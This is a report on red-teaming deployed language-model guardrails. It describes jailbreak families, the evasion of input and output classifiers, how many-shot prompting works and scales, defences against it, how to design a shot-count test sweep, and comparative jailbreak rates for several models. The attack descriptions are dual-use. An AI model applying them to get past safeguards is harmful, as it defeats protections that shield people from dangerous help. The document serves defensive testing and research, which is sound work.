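# Repeated red-teaming of deployed language-model guardrails against known jailbreaks

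## Guardrails, jailbreaks and the reasons for repeating tests

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that stops a deployed language model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and they add filters, monitoring and limits on who may use a model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give the help anyway. Developers and outside testers deliberately attack guardrails to learn whether they work, which is called red-teaming. Much of this work consists of rerunning known, often published techniques on a new model or a changed system to find out whether a protection still works.

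### The path of a request

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems that a chatbot message usually passes through. The service checks who is calling and applies usage limits and content policies. An application then assembles the model's input, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message and sometimes retrieved documents or the results of software tools. The model writes a reply, which goes to the user or sets off some further action. Guardrails can sit at any of these points. For Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

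The first guardrail is the input filter, usually a classifier, which is a separate, smaller model that screens requests and blocks those it flags. On Fable 5, a flagged biology request goes to a less capable model instead (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The developer has to choose how readily the classifier flags requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. This raises the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrails block.

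A jailbreak gets past an input filter by making a harmful request look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, innocent text and had the model put them back together, so the classifier received only fragments of the request.

The next guardrail is the model's own refusal training. The system prompt, the user's words and any third-party documents all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces a boundary between these sources. Attackers exploit this by writing user messages that pass for instructions from the developer or earlier replies by the model.

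An output filter screens the model's replies. An attacker can evade it by having the model disguise its answer, for instance with substitute words that mean little without the prompt. To counter this, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply against the prompt while the model is still writing. Because this takes a lot of compute, they put a classifier that needs less in front of it. In one version, this first classifier screened all traffic and sent about a tenth of it on for further checking. Many false alarms were acceptable at that stage because a flag led to a closer check rather than a refusal.

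Such disguises tend to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. They found this gap worrying because it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The last layer is monitoring after the event. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can act against the accounts involved. This may stop an attacker from continuing, but it cannot take back an answer the attacker already has, and a well-disguised exchange may go undetected here too.

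Test results for a bare model should be read differently from results for the complete service, because the two tests measure different things. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, warns that attacks aimed only at a model may not work on the production system around it, and that tests which ignore the other components will miss weaknesses that real attackers could use (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*).

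### Families of jailbreaks

Researchers sort jailbreaks by mechanism but disagree on the groups. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses seven types, and *Guarding the Guardrails* uses seven largely different ones. Seven families come up often enough in tests to need an introduction.

In a role-play attack, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who would naturally produce the forbidden content, or within a story where it would fit. Many of these attacks circulate as templates into which an attacker can insert almost any request.

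Reasons, evidence or appeals to emotion can persuade a model much as they would a person. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) summarises the work of one group of researchers who listed 40 such techniques from social science.

Encoding hides the request in a cipher, an unusual script or a picture of text. It can get past a filter that does not decode the message, and it can also put the request in a form that was rare in the model's refusal training. Skilled attackers rely on it heavily. Of the 28 realistic jailbreaks collected in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), 19 used ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards.

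False authority means claiming that an official, a policy or the developer has approved the request.

An attacker can invent a conversation history in which the assistant seems to have already complied. *ContextualJailbreak* also describes research finding that models can be better at refusing a harmful question than at resisting unsafe material planted earlier in the conversation. Many-shot prompting takes this approach furthest by filling a long prompt with examples of the assistant complying.

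Multi-turn escalation starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, explains that later requests "inherit the apparent legitimacy of earlier turns".

In automated search, a program, often another language model, writes variants of a prompt, checks how the target responds and keeps the variants that bring it closer to success.

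Real attacks usually combine several of these techniques. An attacker might put an encoded request inside a role-play and follow it with a prepared demand for more detail. A guardrail that stops each technique separately may therefore still fail against the combination.

### How testers keep score

Testers usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts judged to have produced harmful help. If 14 of 200 jailbreak prompts are judged to have done so, the ASR is 7%.

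A jailbreak's measured success rate depends on how many times the tester tries each request and what counts as a success. Some studies try each harmful request once, while others try it many times and record a success if any attempt works. When a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and its rival had one. Against the same guardrail, a request that succeeds on 1% of single tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

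A judge, which may be a person but is often another language model, also has to decide which replies count as harmful. Judges make mistakes, and they can make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful help on half of all attempts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies but also flags 30% of the harmless ones. On the second, it flags a smaller share of both.

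A static attack is fixed in advance. An adaptive attack is revised in response to the target's replies, for example by a program that reads a refusal and rewrites its next prompt accordingly, and is generally more successful. A static attack can still have more than one message. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the safety organisation FAR.AI, sends a prepared follow-up after the model's first answer, but classifies this as static because the follow-up is the same whatever the model wrote.

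Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new technique for each request. To call a jailbreak universal, Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of the target requests, while Timm and colleagues require an attack success rate above 75% in at least one domain. A technique that works on six out of ten chemistry requests would meet only the first standard.

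A regression suite is a stored set of known attacks that testers rerun after changes to catch fixed failures that have come back. OpenAI built something close to this for its image generator DALL-E 3. Human red-teamers had found prompts that led to sexual content and self-harm imagery, among other things. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like these and used them to build an automated test. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that such tests can monitor whether a model still refuses what it should as models and systems evolve.

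### Why a passed test expires

A test result belongs to one version of a system on one date. Four kinds of change can make it out of date.

The model may change, and an average can hide how the change affects individual attacks. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The average attack success rate rose only from 57% on the small Qwen-2.5-7B to 62% on the much larger and newer Qwen3-235B. But the success rate of a cipher attack rose from 14% to 50%, while that of an attack that makes small random changes to the wording fell from 20% to 10%. The cipher attack probably worked more often because the newer model is more capable. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that larger models often understand encodings that smaller ones cannot read, and a model cannot comply with a request it cannot decode. These models are now old, but newer ones also change unevenly.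 In 2026, Timm and colleagues saw xAI's Grok improve in biology between versions 4.3 and 4.5 but do no better in the other domains they tested.

The guardrail may change while the model stays the same. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifier blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a retrained version that cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and the riskier kinds of research. Even so, testers cannot assume that earlier jailbreak results still hold. A harmful request disguised as a biology homework question would probably have failed at launch because the classifier blocked real homework questions too. Once the classifier allows those questions, the disguised request may also get through.

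System prompts need the same caution. Xu and colleagues tested a safety reminder in the system prompt against one strong attack. The reminder cut the attack's successes by 96% on a Llama model but by only 16% on a Mistral model. A company that moves its chatbot to another model but keeps its tested system prompt may therefore lose most of the prompt's protection.

New model features can create new ways to get around guardrails. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused illegal requests when they were typed, but often complied when the instructions appeared as text on top of a picture, which tests using only typed prompts could not have found. Longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, similarly made many-shot prompting possible.

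Attackers keep learning even if the system doesn't change. They share what works on forums and social media, and once a defence becomes effective they look for a way around it. Developers also patch prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly. They instead write new attacks that use the same mechanisms as the public ones. A test suite that reuses the old wording might show only that the developer has blocked that wording.

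Failed test results also become outdated, for the same reasons. Ahmad and colleagues caution that an updated system may no longer have the risks that red-teamers found in an earlier version. An old failure is therefore weak evidence about the current product until someone repeats the attack.

### The dispute over "red-teaming"

People disagree about whether rerunning known jailbreaks counts as red-teaming. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, based on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models, describes the work as manual, exploratory and driven by novelty. The researchers accept that it makes sense to run a battery of existing prompts, but argue that doing so "can never indicate security" and only reveals weaknesses, because a developer can patch a model against a public set of prompts, or train on them. A model can therefore get a perfect score and still have serious vulnerabilities.

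Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly list "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" as one of their eight lessons. They argue that benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined, while a red team can discover new ones. Yet they rely heavily on automation, and their open-source tool PyRIT comes with stored prompts and known attack strategies.

Others use "red-teaming" more broadly. Ahmad and colleagues include both manual red-teaming and an automated kind, in which templates or other models generate the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the term to adversarial testing and jailbreaking in general. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats repeatability as one of the benefits of automating red-teaming. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also runs widely known attacks, but is called a benchmark.

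Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, called red-teaming a "big-tent idea" and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found no consensus on the scope, structure or criteria of red-teaming.

In practice the two camps are closer than their definitions suggest. NVIDIA stores exploits that its red-teamers have found and uses them to test other models with garak, a tool whose full name includes the words "Red-Teaming". Its formal definition of red-teaming, systematic testing to identify vulnerabilities, would also cover rerunning a known attack.

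The objection about security is sound whichever term is used. Passing a suite of known attacks cannot establish that a system is safe from other attacks, and a pass means less if the developer has tuned the product to the suite. A rerun can still show whether particular attacks that failed last time now succeed. An organisation needs to know this after replacing a model or loosening a classifier, and a search for new attacks could easily miss it.

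## Many-shot prompting as a test case

Many-shot prompting fills a long prompt with invented examples, or shots, of the assistant complying. The attack usually gets stronger as the number of shots rises, and researchers have measured how fast. A guardrail that stops it at one prompt length can fail at another, which makes many-shot prompting a good case for working out how to repeat a test.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

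Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate it. In-context learning lets people show a model what they want instead of describing it, and more examples often lead to better answers.

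Many-shot prompting uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt to get around its refusal training. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), used a model without safety training to write hundreds of harmful questions and answers. They shuffled these, formatted them as one long conversation between a user and an assistant, and put the request they wanted answered at the end. A model usually still refuses the final request after a few such examples, but it is much more likely to continue the pattern and answer after hundreds.

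Earlier researchers had tried the technique with a few examples, but most models could not take in enough text for the many-shot version. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post about the research, gives the usual context window at the start of 2023 as about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models could read a million tokens or more, the length of several novels. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts for harmful requests were nearly 70,000 tokens.

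The basic attack also needed access through a programming interface (API), because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented assistant replies. Someone who tested only the chat product could therefore have missed a weakness that any API customer could exploit in the same model.

### The 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They used three kinds of task. The first consisted of requests that broke AI companies' usage policies, such as requests for help with weapons or disinformation. The second consisted of yes-or-no personality questions, which a jailbroken model would answer as a psychopath might. The third consisted of harmless questions, and the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user.

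About 8 shots were enough to produce insults more than half the time, and 256 shots raised the rate above 90%. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions, where around 128 shots were enough to make all of the models adopt the harmful behaviour.

Harmful requests took more shots. The table gives attack success rates on Claude 2.0 for four categories of request.

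| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A tester who stopped at 8 shots would have found almost nothing wrong with this model. The rates were still rising at 205 shots, the longest prompts in the series, so the tests did not reach the worst case.

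A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. The next best attack in the comparison, an automated search called PAIR, succeeded on 2%.

Anil and colleagues also varied the topics of the examples. When the final request was about deception, examples only about discrimination did not work, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as the standard attack. An attacker therefore does not need examples of the exact help they want, as long as the examples are varied enough. Adding another known jailbreak, which pushes the model to begin its answer with agreement, raised the success rate at every prompt length.

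### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength follows a power law, a regular relationship in which each doubling of the number of shots has the same proportional effect. They write it as:

−E[log P(harmful answer | *n* shots)] = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

To calculate the left-hand side, a tester finds the probability P that the model assigns to a prewritten harmful answer after *n* shots. They then take the logarithm, average it over many requests (E stands for this average) and reverse the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. A high NLL means the model is very unlikely to produce the answer, and an NLL of zero means it is certain to.

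On the right, *C* sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, and the exponent α sets how quickly the NLL falls as the attacker adds shots. The NLL is *C* + *K* with one shot and approaches *K* as the number of shots grows. If *K* is above zero, the answer never approaches certainty, however many shots the attacker adds. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so researchers call α the slope and *C* the intercept, which is the line's height at one shot.

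In an invented example where *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is zero, doubling the shots multiplies the NLL by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. Going from 64 to 128 shots lowers it from 1 to 0.71, which raises the probability of the harmful answer from 37% to 49%. Going from one shot to two lowers it from 8 to 5.7 and raises the probability tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.35%, but a tester who sampled a hundred replies at each length would probably see no harmful answers. The NLL can therefore show a guardrail weakening before any attack succeeds.

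The NLL cannot replace the attack success rate, because it measures the probability of one particular wording and a model can give the same harmful help in many other ways. The two measures are close for a one-word answer, but the exact text of an answer several paragraphs long remains extremely improbable even when the model nearly always complies.

The power law is also evidence that the attack may rely on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and common-sense questions, from examples. In a family of Claude models, the larger ones learned faster from examples and had steeper slopes, so attackers needed fewer shots. If the mechanism is the same, developers may find it hard to block the attack without damaging in-context learning.

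### Why fine-tuning only delayed the attack

The obvious fix is fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples. Anil and colleagues first tracked how effective the attack was during Anthropic's normal safety training. They then trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten shots, either demonstrating harmless replies or rewarding them. They tested the models trained on demonstrations with attacks of up to 30 shots.

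In each case the intercept rose but the slope stayed about the same. The trained model was less likely to give a harmful answer at the start, but it went on learning from the attacker's examples at the same rate, so an attacker could make up for the training by adding more shots. If training multiplies *C* by *r*, and *K* is zero, the attacker needs *r*^(1/α) times as many shots to get back to the same probability. With a slope α of 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples the number of shots needed.

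A test at one fixed shot count can mislead in this way. The next table continues the invented example, for a question with only one possible harmful answer. One repair raises *C* from 8 to 16, and the other keeps *C* at 8 but lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.25.

| Shots | Success before repair | After doubling *C* | After halving the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | under 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
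| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

A tester who always uses 16 shots will report the same large improvement for both repairs. With one shot, doubling *C* looks like the better choice. But with *C* doubled, the attack still succeeds 61% of the time at 1,024 shots, as often as it did at 256 shots before the repair.

Anil and colleagues accept that raising the number of shots an attack needs might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. But a developer who later lengthens the window could undo that protection without changing the model's refusal training. An attacker can also add a second jailbreak, which lowers the intercept and therefore the number of shots needed.

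Other researchers have since changed the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples, which included normal conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. In half of the attacks, they replaced the standard markers that show who is speaking with made-up labels. A company that hosts a model can strip the standard markers from users' text, and an attacker would then have to invent substitutes like these.

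At 48 shots, the training cut the share of replies to one set of harmful questions that two judge models rated inappropriate from about 45% to 2%. Extra shots no longer helped the attacker on three of the four sets of test questions, and they helped less than before on the fourth. The trained model did not refuse more harmless requests and could still learn new tasks from examples, but the judges preferred the original model's style in ordinary conversations.

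Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the different result to the made-up labels in their training data. Removing the standard markers also flattened the slope on most question sets even without training, but they suspect this was partly because a small model struggles to follow unfamiliar labels. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels on Claude 2.0 shifted the intercept but did not change the slope.

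The range of prompt lengths may matter as much. Anil and colleagues tested with up to three times as many shots as they used in the targeted training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 or 65 shots, depending on the dataset, and tested with up to 48. Their result is good evidence that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but weaker evidence that it can do so for much longer prompts.

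The paper projects that the attack would start to work again on the fourth set of questions at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. It treats this as out of reach because it gives the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models with prompts of 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could probably use 256 shots.

### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

Anil and colleagues had more success changing the prompt than changing the model. They added a warning before the user's text that the question might be an attempt to trick the model, and a short reminder after the text. At 205 shots, this cut the attack success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%, and it kept the rate low on shorter prompts too. The paper's descriptions of the requests behind these figures differ, with the main text describing them as requests about deception and the appendix as a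 mix of all the harm categories.

Anthropic presents this as one of several methods that classify a prompt and modify it before the model receives it. Classifying first could let a service add warnings only when it suspects an attack. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use.

A similar defence did much worse. The researchers put 20 examples of the assistant refusing harmful questions at the start of the prompt, and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A later experiment suggests that this was because of where the examples were placed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added a single refusal example in different places and attacked Llama-3.1-8B with requests from HarmBench. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58% with it at the start of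 the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the shots, and 4.2% with it after the final request.

This defence also remained effective as the attack grew from 32 to 256 shots, keeping the attack's success rate at about 4% or below on each of four models. False refusals hardly rose on the two models that Chen and colleagues checked. The largest increase was from 1.6% to 3.2%, on one set of harmless requests.

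The tests do not show how well the defence would hold up against someone who knows about the added example and writes a prompt to counter it. The application adds the warning or refusal example when it assembles the prompt, so a software update could also weaken the defence by removing or moving the example, even if the model stays the same.

### Length or content

The first explanation of why many-shot prompting works was that the model learns to comply from examples of compliance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found results that do not fit this explanation well. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They chose 50 harmful requests that models reliably refused when asked directly, and ran each experiment five times with the examples in a different order.

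To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, one study filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The attack's success rate depended mostly on prompt length. Replacing the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers worked about as well, and often better on Llama models. Ordinary prose, a single example repeated many times, and meaningless placeholder text also worked.

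Meaningless text also helped the attacks succeed, which suggests that models were not only learning to copy harmful answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that long prompts weaken refusals whatever they contain. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) similarly reports that long harmless text can undermine refusals and that the position of the request within it matters. In early experiments, OpenAI's o3, working as an agent, refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the request came within a long series of steps.

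Most of Kim and colleagues' prompts also contained a role-play instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. When they used a safe instruction instead, the models largely resisted, though their resistance weakened somewhat near the maximum length. The long text may therefore have been making the role-play jailbreak more effective. Anil and colleagues' standard attack had no such instruction.

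In the 2024 experiments, examples about discrimination failed to elicit help with deception, while more varied examples succeeded. Length alone cannot explain this difference either. Kim and colleagues found that topics made little difference. They suggest that the results might disagree because they took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Models may be better at ignoring harmful examples similar to those in their training data.

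Both effects probably exist, and safety training may change their balance. Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. Before this training, harmful examples made the model more likely to comply and harmless ones did not, as the first explanation predicts. Afterward, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Such training could leave a model exposed to other kinds of long prompts, and a test that used only harmful examples would miss the problem.

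To find the cause, Chen and colleagues tracked how two small models internally represented one harmful request as the number of harmful examples before it rose from 1 to 16. The representation moved steadily away from the region associated with harmful requests and towards the one associated with harmless requests. They interpret this as a form of temporary fine-tuning that happens while the model reads the prompt. The steady movement fits the first explanation, but repeating the measurement with harmless text of equal length would better distinguish the two.

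Kim and colleagues' results also limit where the power law can be used. With the role-play instruction, the success rate first peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. A tester who tried only one intermediate length could have concluded that the models were fairly safe.

### Which models are still vulnerable

Many-shot prompting still works well on small open-weight models. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests on HarmBench, it succeeded up to 63.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and up to 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B without added defences. The paper gives conflicting shot counts for these figures, so the percentages are better read as peak rates than as results for a particular prompt length.

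The attack succeeded less often on larger models from 2024 and 2025, but they were still vulnerable. At 256 shots it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and both rates had risen with the number of shots. It also succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The newest result is from *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), in which many-shot prompting had a 0% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a 50-request version of AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. The standard form of the technique therefore appears to have stopped working on at least one recent commercial model. With only 50 requests tested, the true success rate could still be a few per cent, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

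Attackers have also strengthened the technique. *PANDAS* (2025) describes a version that adds encouraging phrases and examples of mistakes to the invented conversation and selects its content more carefully. When Chen and colleagues used it on AdvBench requests, it raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.8% to 96%. It made almost no difference on GPT-4o, and it also scored 0% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

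Many-shot prompting is now far from the most effective attack on the larger models. On AdvBench, about a tenth of many-shot attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, while every attack on the same model using Crescendo, a multi-turn escalation method, did. Many-shot prompting remains useful to attackers when combined with other techniques, and FAR.AI includes a short form of it, few-shot priming, as one of 67 components in its tests.

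Very long prompts are the largest gap in this evidence. Chen and colleagues stopped at 256 shots and Kim and colleagues at 128,000 tokens. In Anil and colleagues' longest prompts for harmful requests, a shot took up roughly 340 tokens, so a million-token context window could hold nearly 3,000 shots of that size. Testers can infer little about the rest of that range from a low success rate at 256 shots unless they also know how steeply the rate changes as shots are added.

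### Designing a shot-count sweep

A repeated test should therefore sweep a range of prompt lengths. It can begin with no shots, to check that the model refuses the plain request, then go to one shot and double the number of shots up to the longest prompt the product accepts. Doubling keeps the number of test points small and spaces them evenly along the horizontal axis of a log-log plot, where a power law is a straight line.

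Prompts of different lengths should share as much content as possible. Otherwise, a difference in results between 64 and 128 shots might come from a harder set of requests. Anil and colleagues built their longest prompts first and made the shorter ones by cutting examples from the beginning, so every version ended with the same examples and the same request. A tester can reuse the same stored prompts in every test round, but should also write some new examples each time, since a developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

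Given Kim and colleagues' findings, the tester should run a second sweep, over context length. At each length, one version of the prompt contains a few long harmful examples, another contains many short ones, and a control contains harmless text. If the harmless text works as well as the harmful examples, training the model to resist harmful examples is unlikely to be enough. The tester should keep any role-play instruction the same between rounds and also run the prompts without it. Adding one version with substitute speaker labels and one with a second known jailbreak would cover two simple ways for an attacker to lower the intercept.

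At each point the tester records the attack success rate and, where possible, the NLL. Many outside testers can't get the NLL, because it requires access to the model's probabilities. Anil and colleagues left Google's models out of part of their study for this reason. A tester without that access can record the number of shots at which the success rate first passes a chosen level. On Claude 2.0, the success rate passed 10% between 16 and 32 shots for requests about deception, and between 32 and 64 for violent or hateful requests.

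With the NLL, the tester can fit the power law and compare *C*, α and *K* between rounds. It helps to look at the curve first, because a single slope would hide the most important part if success falls and then rises again, as it did for Kim and colleagues. Anil and colleagues also found that an adjusted formula, which levels off at very low shot counts, sometimes fitted better than the simple one. Each round should use the same formula and range of shots, with enough attempts at each point to give a usable confidence interval.

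If the intercept has risen but the slope hasn't changed, the attack probably still works but needs more shots. The tester should use the fitted curve to estimate how many shots would bring the harmful answer back to its old probability, and check whether that many fit in the context window. A slope close to zero is a better sign, but only for the lengths the tester has tried. The starting level still matters, because a model with a flat curve may already comply with no shots.

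Sometimes the bare model's curve stays the same while the complete service blocks more attacks, which means the improvement comes from a filter or a change to the prompt. When a developer lengthens the context window, the newly available lengths are the ones to try first.

Finally, the sweep needs harmless prompts of the same lengths. Customers use long lists of examples to teach models legitimate tasks, and a defence that treats every such list as an attack would score perfectly on the harmful prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for this kind of overreaction by having their model learn a simple number-labelling task from up to 64 examples, before and after training. Including a similar task in each round would show whether the guardrail has started to interfere with ordinary in-context learning.

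## The same attacks run on three Anthropic models

Most of the evidence on many-shot prompting comes from separate groups that tested different models with different prompts, so it reveals little about whether one company's guardrails get stronger from one release to the next. In 2026, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) tested this more directly by attacking three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reported the first round, on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, in June. The institute later added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, and had a new panel of judge models assess the results for all three. Fable 5 resisted the attacks better than the older Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 did worse than either.

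### How the institute ran the attacks

The requests fall into ten categories and 55 subcategories. They range from malware and child exploitation to insults, copyright infringement and financial advice, so some successful attacks matter much more than others. Each subcategory has between 28 and 599 requests, and the overall rates depend heavily on the larger ones.

An automated attacker wrote the jailbreak prompts. The institute used open-weight models with their refusals removed, so that the attacker would not decline to help. The attacker reached the targets through their APIs and could see only the text they returned. AI4I (2026) emphasized this automation more than the percentages when it announced the June results, because the attacks had found weaknesses without human specialists.

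The institute used four families of attack. Static templates change a request in a fixed way, such as by encoding it, splitting it into pieces or placing it in a stock role-play. The six templates produced 46,956 attempts per model. In the persuasion attack, the attacker rewrites the request only once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical scenario. In PAIR, the automated search that did poorly against Claude 2.0, the attacker reads each refusal and rewrites its prompt, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also responds to the target's replies, but it develops several prompts at once. The attacker writes three variants of each prompt, keeps the most promising and repeats this to a depth of three.

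During the attacks, a fast scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five judge models then assessed the flagged replies, and the institute counted a jailbreak only if at least four rated the reply harmful. Among the judges, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the flagged attempts, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20%.

In the two families that the institute ran on all three models, at least one judge voted to count about 3,870 attempts as successes. The four-vote rule excluded about 1,260 of these, or a third. It excluded 45% for Opus 4.8, 39% for Fable 5 and only 17% for Fable 5.1. These figures leave out flagged attempts that no judge confirmed.

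The choice of judges had a large effect on the results. In June the institute used three judges and required two votes, but one judge confirmed nearly every reply, so in effect a reply needed only one vote from the other two. With the new panel, the measured success rate of tree search on Opus 4.8 fell from 11.51% to 8.52% for the same number of attempts. That is almost level with the 8.75% measured for Fable 5.1 under the same judges. Comparing Fable 5.1 with the June figure for Opus 4.8 would wrongly suggest that the newer model resisted tree search better.

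### The matched results

The institute ran only tree search and persuasion on all three models, so the fair comparison uses those two families, with 15,652 attempts per model. The table also includes the families it ran on two models.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
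| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

With this many attempts, the differences in the top row are unlikely to be due to chance. They come mostly from persuasion. Fable 5.1 gave 380 more confirmed harmful replies than Opus 4.8, and persuasion accounts for 362 of them. Persuasion also accounts for about two thirds of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, though tree search became more successful too.

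Fable 5 has the lowest combined rate whether the institute requires one vote or all five. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required. When all five judges must agree, the rates are 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. The judges were unanimous on about half of Fable 5.1's confirmed jailbreaks, compared with about a quarter of Opus 4.8's.

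The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests. It gave harmful help in 21.9% of attempts about exploit development, while neither Fable model gave any. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when an attacker could give a plausible professional reason, such as research into coercion or a compliance team's interest in fraud. It gave harmful help in 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation and 31.7% of those about white-collar crime. Fable 5 was the strongest model overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

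The combined figure could therefore mislead a company choosing between these models. For a coding product, Fable 5.1 looks much safer than Opus 4.8, because its combined rate in cybersecurity was 1.17%, against 9.24% for Opus 4.8. The ranking can also depend on the form of attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study of closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) got a different ranking when they paired single-turn with multi-turn attacks than when they used either alone.

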